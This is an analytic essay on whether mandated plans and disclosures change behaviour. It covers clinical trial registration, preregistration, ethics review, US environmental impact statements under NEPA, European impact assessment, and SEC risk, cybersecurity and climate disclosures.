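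Trial registration was meant to let outsiders catch these changes. Researchers enter a trial's design and outcomes in a public database before it starts, and anyone can later compare the entry with the results. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks in late 2015. In 58 of 67 trials (87%), they found discrepancies serious enough to write to the journal. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five outcomes per trial without saying so. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters. All five had endorsed reporting guidelines that tell authors to declare such changes, so public plans and published rules were not enough without enforcement by editors.

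Psychologists have adopted a similar practice called preregistration, usually by choice. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined 27 early preregistered studies in *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. About half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, and more than half added one. But the researchers did not find good evidence that the added hypotheses were more likely to be statistically significant, so some of these departures may have been carelessness or sensible changes of mind.

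The same group's *Preregistration in Practice* (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies were no less likely to report positive results, but they usually had larger samples and more often included a calculation of the sample size they needed. These results fit the idea that writing a plan makes researchers think harder about design but does little to restrain what they report. However, the researchers who preregistered had chosen to do so, and they may have been more careful to begin with.

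The results are more striking where reviewers judge the plan. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and commits to publishing the article whatever they find. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of the registered reports examined supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary psychology articles. The comparison is uneven because many of the registered reports were attempts to repeat earlier work. The promise to publish probably also explains part of the difference, since researchers no longer needed a positive result to get published.

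### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) is the most quoted evidence that registration changes science. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

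ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, opened in 2000. If earlier researchers had been choosing their primary outcome after seeing the data, registration would have stopped them and the success rate would have fallen. Kaplan and Irvin found some support for this. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome, so the researchers could have announced many more successes if they had been free to choose among outcomes afterwards. But someone would have to check the old protocols to find out whether the earlier researchers had in fact switched outcomes.

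Kaplan and Irvin also tested two other explanations. The proportion of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo had not changed, and industry co-funding was unrelated to the chance of a positive result. Three other explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary care for heart patients improved greatly over the period, which left new drugs less room to help. Earlier researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. Journals were also adopting stricter reporting standards around the same time. In addition, the year 2000 is an imprecise dividing line because registration became compulsory in stages. Leading journals began to require it only in 2005, and Congress widened the legal duty in 2007. Many of the trials published soon after 2000 had started before the registry existed.

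A comparison within a single year avoids most of these problems. *Association Between Trial Registration and Positive Study Findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,122 trials from many fields of medicine, all published in December 2012 and about half of them registered. After adjustment for other differences, registered trials were 13% less likely to report a positive result, whereas the success rate in the heart trials had fallen by 86%. The two sets of trials are very different, and researchers who registered their trials may have differed from those who didn't in ways that nobody recorded. But the gap between the two figures suggests that registration accounts for a modest part of the change in heart research, and that better treatment and harder questions probably account for much of the rest.

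### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

IRBs protect the people who take part in studies. Under federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so a board can approve an AI project without asking who might misuse the resulting system. Stanford University set up a separate panel to fill this gap. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), who ran the panel, describe its first year in *Ethics and Society Review*.

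The panel, made up of faculty from several disciplines, worked with a large AI grant programme at the university. Applicants wrote a short statement about the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. The programme first judged proposals on their merits, then sent the ones it wanted to fund to the panel. Researchers could not receive the money until they had completed the review. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse, and datasets that left some groups out.

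The review panel asked for further discussion of 10 of the 35 smaller proposals (29%), and eventually cleared every project. All 26 researchers who responded to the evaluation were willing to go through the review again, and 15 of them (58%) felt that it had influenced the design of their project. With so few responses, the true share who felt this way could be anywhere from 37% to 77%.

The figure is encouraging, because most of the studies of data management plans did not ask whether planning had changed the work. But researchers who hope for more grants from the same university have reason to be polite about its review process. "Influenced the design" could mean anything from a new dataset to an extra paragraph, and the survey could not show whether people later did what they had promised. Researchers' accounts of their own work can also be wrong. When Chan and colleagues asked the Danish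 trialists whether they had left any outcomes unreported, 42 of the 49 who answered yes or no said they had not, despite clear evidence to the contrary in their own protocols and articles.

A funder could test the Stanford process fairly cheaply by requiring the risk statement from a random half of its applicants. Outsiders would then compare the finished projects without knowing which applicants had to write one.

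### Burden and deterrence

Critics say that ethics boards mostly slow down harmless research. *Ethical Overkill*, an editorial republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, cites a 2010 survey of 45 institutions that had each reviewed the same protocol. The reviews produced no substantial changes, and most of the edits inserted standard institutional language. Researchers have documented such burdens far more thoroughly than the benefits of review. The University of Pennsylvania, home to a consortium that studies research oversight, says this is partly because harm that a board prevented is harder to observe than harm that occurred.

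Defenders of ethics review can reply that boards influence research mostly before anyone submits a protocol, because researchers don't propose what they know a board will refuse. If so, even a very effective board would see mostly acceptable protocols and make mostly small changes. A useless board might leave the same record, so counting refusals and edits cannot settle the argument. The survey of 45 institutions is good evidence against making dozens of boards review one protocol, but it shows little about what the researchers would have proposed if they had expected no review.

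Researchers can ignore the advice of an ethics committee that has no veto. In 2024, a University of Zurich ethics committee reviewed a plan to test whether AI-written comments could change people's minds on a Reddit forum. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers went ahead without telling the forum's users, even though the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. After the moderators objected publicly in 2025, the university promised stricter review. A veto is supposed to stop researchers from doing what their reviewers have advised against, as happened here. However, a board with a veto might have approved the study anyway, and one case can't show how often this happens.

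Deterrence is also a plausible defence of reviewing a risky drug trial, where a careless researcher could kill someone, but a weak defence of reviewing a low-risk survey, where there is little to deter and the paperwork still takes time. The US government has partly accepted this. Its revised rules, in full effect since 2020, exempt more kinds of study and drop periodic review for many low-risk ones. They also require most HHS-funded studies that span several institutions to use a single review board.

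Researchers could use these changes to test the critics' claim. If the duplicate local reviews had been protecting participants, HHS-funded studies should have become more dangerous once those reviews stopped. In 2022 the FDA was still only considering its own single-board rule, so privately funded drug trials from those years could serve as a comparison group. The main difficulty would be finding comparable records of harm. During the revision, officials considered requiring researchers to report adverse events to a central federal database, but dropped the idea after many commenters questioned whether the figures would be a valid measure.

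## Do environmental impact statements change what gets built?

The law behind the environmental impact statement (EIS) gives nobody the power to stop a dam or a pipeline, whereas an ethics board can stop a study it considers too dangerous. The US federal agency that wants to build or license the project is responsible for the statement and then decides whether the project goes ahead. The statement can therefore change what gets built only if the agency learns something from it, opponents use it, or the agency fears that a court will find it inadequate.

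### From proposal to lawsuit

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law on 1 January 1970, requires a "detailed statement" before any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. Most federal actions don't need one. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), a rule from the White House office that advises agencies on NEPA, describes two lighter options. Agencies can exempt whole categories of action that normally do little harm, or write a shorter environmental assessment if they expect no significant effects or don't know whether there will be any.

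An agency preparing a full EIS first decides what to study, a step called scoping. It compares the proposal with alternatives, such as another route or not building at all, and traditionally publishes a draft. Other agencies, Native American tribes and members of the public comment on the draft, and the agency responds to their main objections in the final version. It then announces and explains its decision. Opponents can sue, usually arguing that the agency ignored an important effect or a reasonable alternative.

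Challengers can't argue that the agency made a bad choice. The leading case is *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1989. The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. Its impact statement predicted that new development around the resort could pollute the valley's air and shrink the winter range of a herd of mule deer. The statement also listed ways to limit the harm, such as buying land along the deer's migration routes and putting up road signs, but most of these were up to the state or the county. An appeals court held that the Forest Service had to develop proper protective measures before it issued a permit.

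The Supreme Court disagreed, writing that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency must discuss mitigation (steps to reduce the harm) in reasonable detail, but NEPA does not require it to adopt any. The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it had expected the entire deer herd to be lost.

The Court also remarked that NEPA's procedures are "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision", but it offered no evidence for this claim about how agencies behave. The ski resort was never built, but disputes over it lasted many years, so its fate is weak evidence of what the statement achieved.

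### The law since 2025

Some lower courts continued to examine statements closely. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that these courts turned a procedural duty into a powerful tool for defeating major projects, although the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenger.

The justices largely sided with such critics in the case that gave the article its title. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, but an appeals court cancelled the approval because the board had not fully analysed the effects of the extra drilling and refining. In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. It held that courts must give agencies "substantial deference" over what a statement covers and in how much detail, and that the board did not have to study separate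 projects it had no power to control. Three of the eight justices reached the same result on narrower grounds. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) argues that agencies with wider powers, such as those that lease public land for drilling, may still have to consider the effects of burning the fuel. But opponents of a project also have less to gain from winning in court, because a judge need not cancel the approval while the agency fixes an inadequate statement, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*.

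The White House has withdrawn the regulations governing how agencies carry out NEPA. These dated from 1978 and required agencies to seek public comment on a draft. President Trump revoked the order behind them in January 2025, and the Council on Environmental Quality removed them that spring. The Council received about 108,000 comments on the removal, most of them form letters, and made it final in January 2026 without changes. Agencies now follow their own procedures. Under the Council's guidance, which Harvard Law School's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* describes as non-binding, they need to consider only the "proposed action at hand".

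Congress wants to go further. On 1 December 2026 the House voted 249 to 176 to pass the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act and sent it to the president (Groetzinger 2026, *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands*). The bill would limit the scope and length of NEPA reviews and the duration of lawsuits, according to Geman (2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*). The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, warned that opponents would have only 150 days to sue.

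### How often projects change

Most research on outcomes concerns environmental impact assessment (EIA) in Europe, where a developer usually pays consultants to write the report and a public authority considers it when deciding whether to approve the project. In *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004) reviewed the available studies and found that assessment moderately influenced both designs and decisions.

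In a 1993 British study, Kobus and Lee found minor design changes in 47% of cases and major ones in 11%. They had only 19 questionnaires, so about nine projects had minor changes and two had major ones. The true share with major changes could be from 1% to 33%. Other British studies found changes in roughly half to two-thirds of cases, and a Dutch survey of 100 projects found an effect on design in 52%. Developers mostly made small adjustments or added mitigation, and seldom moved a project or replaced it with something different.

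Researchers also disagree about what counts as a major change. Wood and colleagues examined 18 assessments in Britain, Germany and Spain in 1996, and reported modifications in 95% of cases. They rated three-quarters of the British modifications as major, which is hard to reconcile with Kobus and Lee's 11%. A different team judged each country, and the teams may have had different standards.

Developers revise their plans for many reasons, so a change made during an assessment was not necessarily caused by it. Wood and Jones came closest to measuring the effect in a 1997 study of 40 British decisions. About 35% of planning officers said the assessment had a substantial or considerable influence on their recommendation. But the officers thought that only one decision (3%) would have been reversed without it. In 47% of cases, they thought it made no difference to the decision. In the other half,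 they thought it didn't change the outcome but had other benefits, such as providing information for setting conditions on the project.

Even with so few cases, assessment is unlikely to have reversed more than about 14% of decisions of this kind. However, the officers were guessing what would have happened without assessment, and they could only judge the projects that reached them, so they may not have known about developers who dropped destructive plans before applying.

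People's general impressions of influence are less reliable still. When two Dutch ministries reviewed ten assessments in 1994, the results depended on the evidence they used:

| Evidence used | Effective | Ineffective | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project documents | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Documents and a reconstruction of the case | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Opinions of the people involved | 6 | 2 | 1 |

(The tenth project in the last row had no authorisation decision.) The people involved may have known about effects that were never written down. They may also have wanted to believe that their work mattered. Wood and Jones found a similar gap in Britain, where officials credited assessments with an influence that did not appear in the official reports on the projects.

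An international survey that Sadler published in 1996 has the same weakness. More than half of its 324 respondents belonged to the International Association for Impact Assessment, the profession's own body. Of all respondents, 69% thought assessment was very or moderately influential in decisions. The researcher Emmelin asked of such findings, "what else would one expect an emerging profession to state?" Even these respondents were much less confident about specific results, and only 18% thought that assessment always or often avoided irreversible changes.

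More recent surveys still rely mainly on practitioners. *The Effectiveness of EIA as an Instrument for Environmental Governance* combined a literature review with online surveys in the Netherlands and the UK, and judged assessment about equally effective in both countries at bringing environmental concerns into decisions. Runhaar, Gommers and colleagues (2019), in *The effectiveness of environmental assessment in Flanders*, report that practitioners in four countries gave the legal requirement as the main reason assessment works. This offers some support for making assessment compulsory, but these practitioners earn their living from the requirement. Bond, Pope and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining the political nature of Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA)*, note that every country now requires EIA, yet considerable research has not produced convincing evidence that it makes decisions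 more accountable through objective science.

They suspect that governments like EIA partly because nobody agrees on what an assessment is for. If its purpose is unclear, a powerful developer can get the decision it wants and still point to the assessment as proof that somebody weighed the evidence. This would explain how EIA has spread so widely with so little evidence behind it. Another possible explanation is that governments copy each other's laws and sign treaties that call for assessments.

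Cashmore, Bond and Cobb (2007), in *The Contribution of Environmental Assessment to Sustainable Development*, interviewed 29 people involved in three English projects: filling old mines under a World Heritage Site, building an offshore wind farm and cleaning up a former chemical weapons plant. The mine project's documents compared seven general strategies and four ways of filling the void, but the assessment manager acknowledged that the team had identified its preferred method before it bid for the work. The assessment still made some difference within that choice. The people writing it met regularly with the engineers to discuss which historic features to save and how to replace bat habitat.

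### Do the predictions and promises hold up?

An impact statement is a set of forecasts that can be checked after construction. *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (Culhane, Friesema and Beecher, 1987) checked 239 forecasts from 29 US statements. Few were plainly wrong, but fewer than a third were clearly close to what happened. Many were so vague that they could hardly be wrong. A forecast such as "some effect on water quality" gives a court or a critic little to hold the agency to.

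The English cases suggest that this problem persisted 20 years later. Cashmore and colleagues found that assessors seldom used rigorous scientific methods to make the 916 predictions in the three assessments. An assessment can also depend heavily on basic facts that nobody has collected. For example, surveys for the wind farm found that the regional population of the common scoter, a sea duck, was about 100 times larger than people had thought, which made it internationally important. The assessment therefore added to knowledge, and probably nobody would have paid for the surveys without it.

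There is less evidence on whether developers carry out the mitigation they promise. If a developer wins approval by promising to replace a wetland and then doesn't, the assessment may have left the environment worse off than if the project had been refused. The English projects proposed 453 mitigation measures, but construction had not started on any of the projects when they were studied. The review *Environmental impact assessments around the world do not meet scientific standards* reports that assessments in many countries treat mitigation as effective without evidence. Some described the measures ambiguously or left it unclear whether anyone would carry them out.

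Projects also change after assessment. A British study by Frost, cited in a 2004 review by Cashmore and colleagues, found that in half of cases the design changed after the report was published. Such changes can make the promised mitigation obsolete. A promise of mitigation is more dependable if the authority writes it into the permit. The English mine project received consent with 54 conditions and the weapons site with 29, although the 2007 study found that the assessments played only a limited part in setting them. Under *Robertson*, opponents in the United States cannot use NEPA itself to make an agency adopt mitigation, so they need a permit condition or another law.

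### Keeping projects below the threshold

A rule that applies only to large or harmful projects gives developers a reason to propose smaller ones, or to divide one project into several. The European Court of Justice considered this risk in a 1999 case against Ireland. Ireland required an assessment of peat extraction only when a site covered at least 50 hectares. The court noted that no peat project in the country had ever gone through an assessment, even though small operations had become mechanised and were steadily destroying bogs. It ruled that Ireland could not exempt projects on size alone.

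The Irish case shows that a threshold can leave a whole industry outside the rule. But the bogs may have been small to begin with, so it doesn't show that anyone shrank a project to avoid the rule. Better evidence of that would be a cluster of projects just under the limit and a gap just above it. English solar farms have shown this pattern under a planning rule that determined who gave consent, not whether a project needed an EIA. Until the end of 2025, central government decided on solar farms of more than 50 megawatts and local councils decided on smaller ones, and developers proposed large numbers just below 50. This shows that developers will resize a project to avoid a slower procedure. Researchers could look for the same pattern around the size limits in EIA laws.

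Assessment rules can change what gets built even when developers avoid the assessment. A developer who clears 49 hectares instead of 80 to avoid one does less damage because of the rule, though researchers have no assessment to study. Splitting the 80 hectares into two applications doesn't reduce the area cleared.

American agencies must write a full environmental impact statement when a project's effects would be significant, rather than when the project exceeds a certain size. If an agency adds enough mitigation to a project, it can conclude that the remaining effects will not be significant and write the shorter assessment. This may benefit the public, since the mitigation comes sooner and costs less to document. But the benefit depends on the agency carrying out the mitigation it promised, with less public scrutiny than a full statement would bring.

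### Effects before anyone publishes a statement

Defenders of NEPA argue that studies of finished statements miss its main effects, which occur much earlier. The best-known version of this argument is Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), based on the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers. To write statements that would survive in court, the agencies had to hire biologists and other environmental specialists, and engineers who had previously ignored such people now needed their cooperation. Outside environmental groups strengthened the specialists' position, because a specialist who warned that the agency would lose a lawsuit was harder to overrule than one who warned only of environmental harm.

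As with ethics review, the prospect of scrutiny may also deter people from proposing their worst ideas. It may lead developers and agencies to improve a proposal before anyone outside sees it, too. The timing of design changes in Wood and Jones's British sample fits this second effect: developers changed 31% of projects only before they published the report, and 16% only afterwards. A planning officer who sees the improved version might honestly say that the assessment made no difference to the decision.

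The three English cases partially test the argument about specialists, and they gave it little support. Cashmore and colleagues found that responsibility for assessments had not significantly changed whom public bodies hired or how they trained staff. Of 14 officials and councillors who described their training, five had received none, including an archaeological officer who had worked on more than 20 assessments. When asked whether the council had learned from the mine project, a council employee said he had recently watched other projects "drop themselves right in it". The clearest change in staff and culture was at a campaign group, which became more technical because it wanted officials to take it seriously.

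I would not expect Taylor's mechanism to work as well in England, however.

In England, the developer's consultants write the report and officials only read it, so a council has less need to employ specialists than a US agency that is responsible for its own statements. The research also covered at most five years, whereas supporters of the theory expect an organisation's values to change over decades. The English evidence counts against the more ambitious claims about transforming government, but it does not settle whether NEPA changed the Forest Service.

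Staff records would help settle that. If Taylor was right, agencies that wrote many statements in the 1970s should have hired more specialists than similar agencies that wrote few, and their projects should have become less damaging as the specialists arrived. Internal files could show whether engineers dropped or altered plans after a specialist objected. To test for deterrence, researchers would need records of projects that agencies and developers considered but never proposed. Such records are patchy, and companies have little reason to share theirs.

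The recent changes in the law provide another test. If agencies behaved well mainly because they feared losing in court, their projects should become more harmful as that fear recedes, especially in regions where judges used to be strict. If specialists and habits matter more, the harm should increase more slowly and follow staff cuts. Agencies now have their own procedures, so researchers could also compare agencies that still invite public comment on drafts with those that don't. But much else changed at the same time, and a new administration with different priorities might have approved more harmful projects under the old rules too.

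### What the statements cost

Critics of NEPA complain mostly about delay. In 2020 the Council on Environmental Quality reported that a full EIS took an average of four and a half years and that the final document averaged more than 600 pages. In its railway decision, the Supreme Court partly blamed the courts. It said "litigation-averse agencies" took ever more time and wrote ever longer statements because a judge might fault them for omissions.

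An agency that adds 200 pages to protect itself in court may also make the statement less useful to the person making the decision. The assessment for the English mine project ran to 876 pages, and planning officers on two of the three English projects admitted that they did not have time to read everything. They relied on specialist public bodies to point out problems.

Defenders reply that lawsuits are rare. Columbia Law School cites Ruple and Race, who studied 1,499 federal court cases and found that opponents challenged only one in 450 NEPA decisions between 2001 and 2013, and that litigation was falling. Agencies also won most of the cases. In a second study, Adelman found that most federal energy projects either go through a streamlined review or avoid federal regulation altogether.

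These are good reasons to doubt that NEPA lawsuits hold up most construction, but the average of one lawsuit per 450 decisions understates the risk for a large project. Most NEPA decisions are routine exemptions that opponents have little reason to challenge. If full statements make up 1% of all decisions and attract half of the lawsuits, opponents challenge about one full statement in nine. That risk is high enough to concern an agency's lawyers.

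Counting lawsuits also misses what agencies do to avoid them. Defenders who argue that the fear of lawsuits improves projects therefore cannot use the small number of lawsuits to show that this fear is a small burden. Critics who believe that agencies spend years guarding against lawsuits should accept that some of that work may improve the projects.

The average of four and a half years includes time that some projects would have spent waiting anyway for money, other permits or a settled design, so it doesn't measure the delay that NEPA causes. Estimating that delay would require comparing similar projects with and without a full statement, which is hard because the projects that need one are usually larger and more controversial.

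People disagree about whether the benefits justify the time and money. In the Dutch survey of 100 projects, respondents judged that the benefits, after allowing for these, were large or reasonable in 40% of cases, small in 30% and absent in 30%. Hochstetler (2017), in *Environmental impact assessment*, found less satisfaction in Brazil, which has some of the strongest procedures in Latin America. Businesses and economic officials there called assessment ineffective because it was slow and expensive, while environmental and community activists did so because it did not deliver the sustainable development they wanted.

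## Do corporate risk disclosures change what companies do?

Unlike an environmental impact statement, the risk disclosure in a US company's annual report isn't tied to any particular decision. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, may ask questions about the report, but they do not approve or reject the business it describes. The disclosure could still change conduct if investors react to it or if managers learn something by writing it. It also gives the company some protection from lawsuits, which affects what companies write.

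### Warnings as a legal shield

Since 2005 the SEC has required most listed companies to include a risk factor section in their annual reports, and to update it each quarter if necessary. The section originally had to cover "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky". A company might list its dependence on one large customer, a pending lawsuit or a possible rise in interest rates. It does not have to estimate how likely these risks are, or say what it will do about them.

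Many companies had already been publishing such lists for a decade. In 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which made it harder for shareholders to sue over failed predictions. If a company forecasts that its sales will grow by 20%, but they fall and its share price drops, shareholders might sue, claiming the forecast misled them. The act's "safe harbor" protects the company if it accompanied the forecast with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the results differ. A company that had warned it might lose its largest customer is therefore much better protected from such a lawsuit if that customer leaves.

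Nelson and Pritchard, in *Shift from Voluntary to Mandatory Disclosure of Risk Factors*, compared the voluntary lists of 1996 to 2005 with the compulsory ones that followed. In the voluntary period, companies with a high risk of being sued wrote more, revised the text more from year to year and made it easier to read. After 2005, companies with a low risk became more like them, although the high-risk companies still wrote significantly more. The mandate therefore clearly changed the documents of companies that had previously seen little benefit in writing them.

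Nelson and Pritchard also checked whether the disclosures helped investors predict the volatility of a company's shares. Before the mandate, high-risk companies' disclosures were significantly more informative than those of low-risk companies. Afterwards, there was no statistically detectable difference between the two groups. They take this as a sign that the low-risk companies caught up, which is plausible given how much more those companies wrote. But the gap could also have closed because the high-risk companies' disclosures became less informative.

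The mandate also changed how managers talked about the future. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, compared companies that began listing their risks only when the SEC required it with companies that already did so. After the mandate, the late starters became more willing than the others to make forecasts in words, particularly optimistic ones. Huang and colleagues think the compulsory warnings gave these managers new legal protection, so they worried less about lawsuits. Investors benefited from better information about these companies. The study does not show whether the managers ran their companies any more carefully.

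The legal protection also encourages companies to write too much. Courts and regulators are less likely to find a risk disclosure inadequate if it is long and standardised, according to research by Cazier and colleagues summarised in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026). Lawyers drafting these disclosures therefore have good reason to include every risk they can think of. Another study cited in that paper found that annual reports grew by 150% between 1996 and 2013, largely because companies wrote more about risk factors, internal controls and the valuation of assets. In January 2026 the SEC said it wanted to reform its disclosure rules to avoid an "avalanche of immaterial information", as the law firm Taft reports in *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements*.

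### Whether the warnings tell investors anything

Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them in their risk factor sections. Companies also devoted more of the section to the types of risk they were more exposed to, such as legal risk. The criticism that these sections are boilerplate, meaning stock phrases that would fit almost any company, is therefore not entirely true. The disclosures were also related to the volatility of the company's shares and to its value, which suggests that investors used them. Hope and colleagues later found that share prices reacted more strongly to more specific disclosures.

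These results count against the idea that the whole section is padding. However, Campbell and colleagues used reports from the first few years of the mandate. Beatty and colleagues, whom Haapamäki and Sihvonen also cite, found that the market reacted less to risk factors after the 2008 financial crisis. Investors may have learned to skim them.

A mandate can also make warnings less informative to investors by making them more common. Before the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, few companies mentioned it in their risk factors, but those that did were more likely to suffer a breach later. Many more companies mentioned it after the guidance, and Li and colleagues found that the link between warnings and later breaches weakened.

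In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that requires a separate section on cybersecurity. A company must describe how it identifies and manages threats, how its board oversees the work, and which managers are responsible. The new section is closer to a planning document than the risk factors are, because the company has to explain what it does about those threats.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen analysed 3,440 of these sections from 2024, the first year of the requirement. The typical company kept its 26 or so sentences about cybersecurity in the risk factors and added 29 more in the new section. About three-quarters of the risk-factor sentences described possible attacks and the damage they could cause, while most of the new ones described risk management and oversight.

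But the new sections were not very specific. They averaged 739 words, of which only about one in 20 was a concrete detail such as a name, number or date. AI-generated summaries of the sections were on average 59% shorter, which the researchers used as a measure of redundancy. (Earlier research using the same measure found 79% redundancy in the section where managers discuss their financial results.) Companies at greater risk of lawsuits wrote shorter and less specific sections.

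A company's security record made little difference to what it wrote. Companies that had previously disclosed a cyberattack wrote sections of about the same length, redundancy and specificity as those that had not, after the researchers accounted for size, industry and other characteristics. Companies with known weaknesses in their computer controls did not differ either. Before the mandate, a breach had been one of the best predictors that a company would write more about cybersecurity. Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest that the rule set a common minimum, which removed the reason for companies with a bad record to stand out. Companies may also have good reason to be vague, since attackers can read the reports.

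Investors seem to have ignored these differences. Among 1,204 filings that did not coincide with an earnings announcement, share prices and trading volumes moved no more when the cybersecurity section was longer, more specific or less padded. Financial analysts also did not ask US companies significantly more about cybersecurity, compared with foreign companies outside the rule. The sections may contain little of value, or investors may already get the important news from the separate reports that companies must file after a serious breach.

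Four industry experts interviewed for the same paper thought the rule's main value was internal, because formal documentation helps boards oversee cybersecurity and makes it clearer who is accountable. If so, a required document might change conduct even if no investor reads it. Some business groups had warned that companies would model their security on the SEC's list of topics instead of their own needs. Neither view has been tested against the most important outcome, whether companies subject to the rule suffer fewer or less damaging breaches.

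### A risk that had already happened

Even a warning that is literally true can mislead. In the mid-2010s, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan harvested data on tens of millions of Facebook users. His company sold data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, which used it to profile American voters for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign. Facebook privately asked both companies to delete the data, and they said they had. Shareholders alleged that Facebook's annual report for 2016 still presented outsiders' misuse of user data as purely hypothetical, according to a federal court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

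A sentence such as "if outsiders misuse our users' data, our business could suffer" is still true after outsiders have misused the data. But a reader who sees "if" will probably assume the misuse hasn't happened yet. The problem is what the company left out, so checking each sentence for errors would not reveal it.

In March 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica had kept the data. Facebook's shares fell by about 18%, which cut the company's value by roughly $100 billion, according to Midpage's case summary, *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc*. A trial judge dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit, but an appeals court revived part of it, and Facebook took the case to the Supreme Court. *Facebook Seeks Supreme Court Review of Item 105 Risk Factor Disclosures* (Canty, Ormsbee and Stiene, 2024), written by lawyers at a firm that represents investors, describes the question as whether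 a company can mislead investors by calling a risk hypothetical without mentioning that it has already happened. The justices heard the case in November 2024 but dismissed it 16 days later without answering the question (Supreme Court Case Tracker, *Facebook, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Amalgamated Bank, et al*). In February 2026 the trial judge ruled that Facebook's parent company, Meta, must defend itself against some of the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Stuck With Part of Investors' Cambridge Analytica Lawsuit* (2026).

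The company can reasonably argue that investors know risk factors are about the future, and that describing every past incident would make the sections even longer. This is a good reason not to list every stolen laptop, but a much weaker one for leaving out the misuse of data on tens of millions of people. The threat of a lawsuit may not make warnings more informative, though, because a cautious lawyer could protect most companies by writing that they "have experienced, and may again experience" such incidents, which would be true of nearly all of them.

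### Climate warnings and emissions

The studies of the 2005 and 2023 rules measure what companies wrote and how investors reacted, but not what companies did about their risks. The most direct evidence of what companies did comes from climate change. The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Disclosure Related to Climate Change* (2010) explained how its existing rules applied to the subject. The guidance technically created no new legal obligations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SEC Climate Change Disclosure Guidance* (2013). Each company still had to judge whether climate change was important enough to its business to mention.

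Accounting researchers used the guidance as a natural experiment. They searched the risk factors in annual reports from 2005 to 2015 for 64 terms related to climate change, then compared companies that disclosed climate risks with companies that did not, before and after the guidance. The disclosing companies took up more environmentally helpful practices and cut back on harmful ones, relative to the others. Their carbon emissions also fell, both in total and relative to the size of the business. The changes in conduct were larger at companies under more pressure from outsiders who cared about the climate, and at companies whose business was more sensitive to the climate.

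If the disclosures caused these changes, they had a large effect despite containing very little. The chicken producer Sanderson Farms, for example, warned in 2013 that bad weather, which climate change might worsen, could affect the supply of corn and soybean meal for its birds. The warning is useful to investors but commits the company to nothing. Still, a manager who has to write such a paragraph may think about the problem for the first time, and an environmental group or pension fund may use it to start a conversation with the company.

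The study's main weakness is its comparison group. The guidance applied to every company that files annual reports with the SEC, including those that disclosed nothing about climate because they had decided they had nothing to disclose. A power company that expects new limits on carbon has good reason both to warn investors and to cut its emissions, and it might have done both without the guidance. The two groups had similar climate practices before 2010, but the disclosing companies may have been about to come under more pressure. Companies under outside pressure changed more, which could mean that pressure made disclosure more effective or that it caused the changes by itself.

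In 2010, at the same time as the SEC's guidance, the EPA began requiring large emitters to measure and report their greenhouse gas emissions. These were probably the companies with the most reason to mention climate risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies faced few, if any, SEC penalties for failing to disclose, and observers described enforcement of the guidance as negligible. The study is therefore good evidence that companies that wrote about climate risk also became cleaner, but weaker evidence that the guidance was the reason.

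### When companies have to publish numbers

Mine owners provide a fairer comparison. In 2010 Congress required those registered with the SEC to include their mine-safety records, which were already public, in their financial reports. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners were not registered. It found that the requirement reduced injuries and the number of violations inspectors recorded, but also reduced labour productivity.

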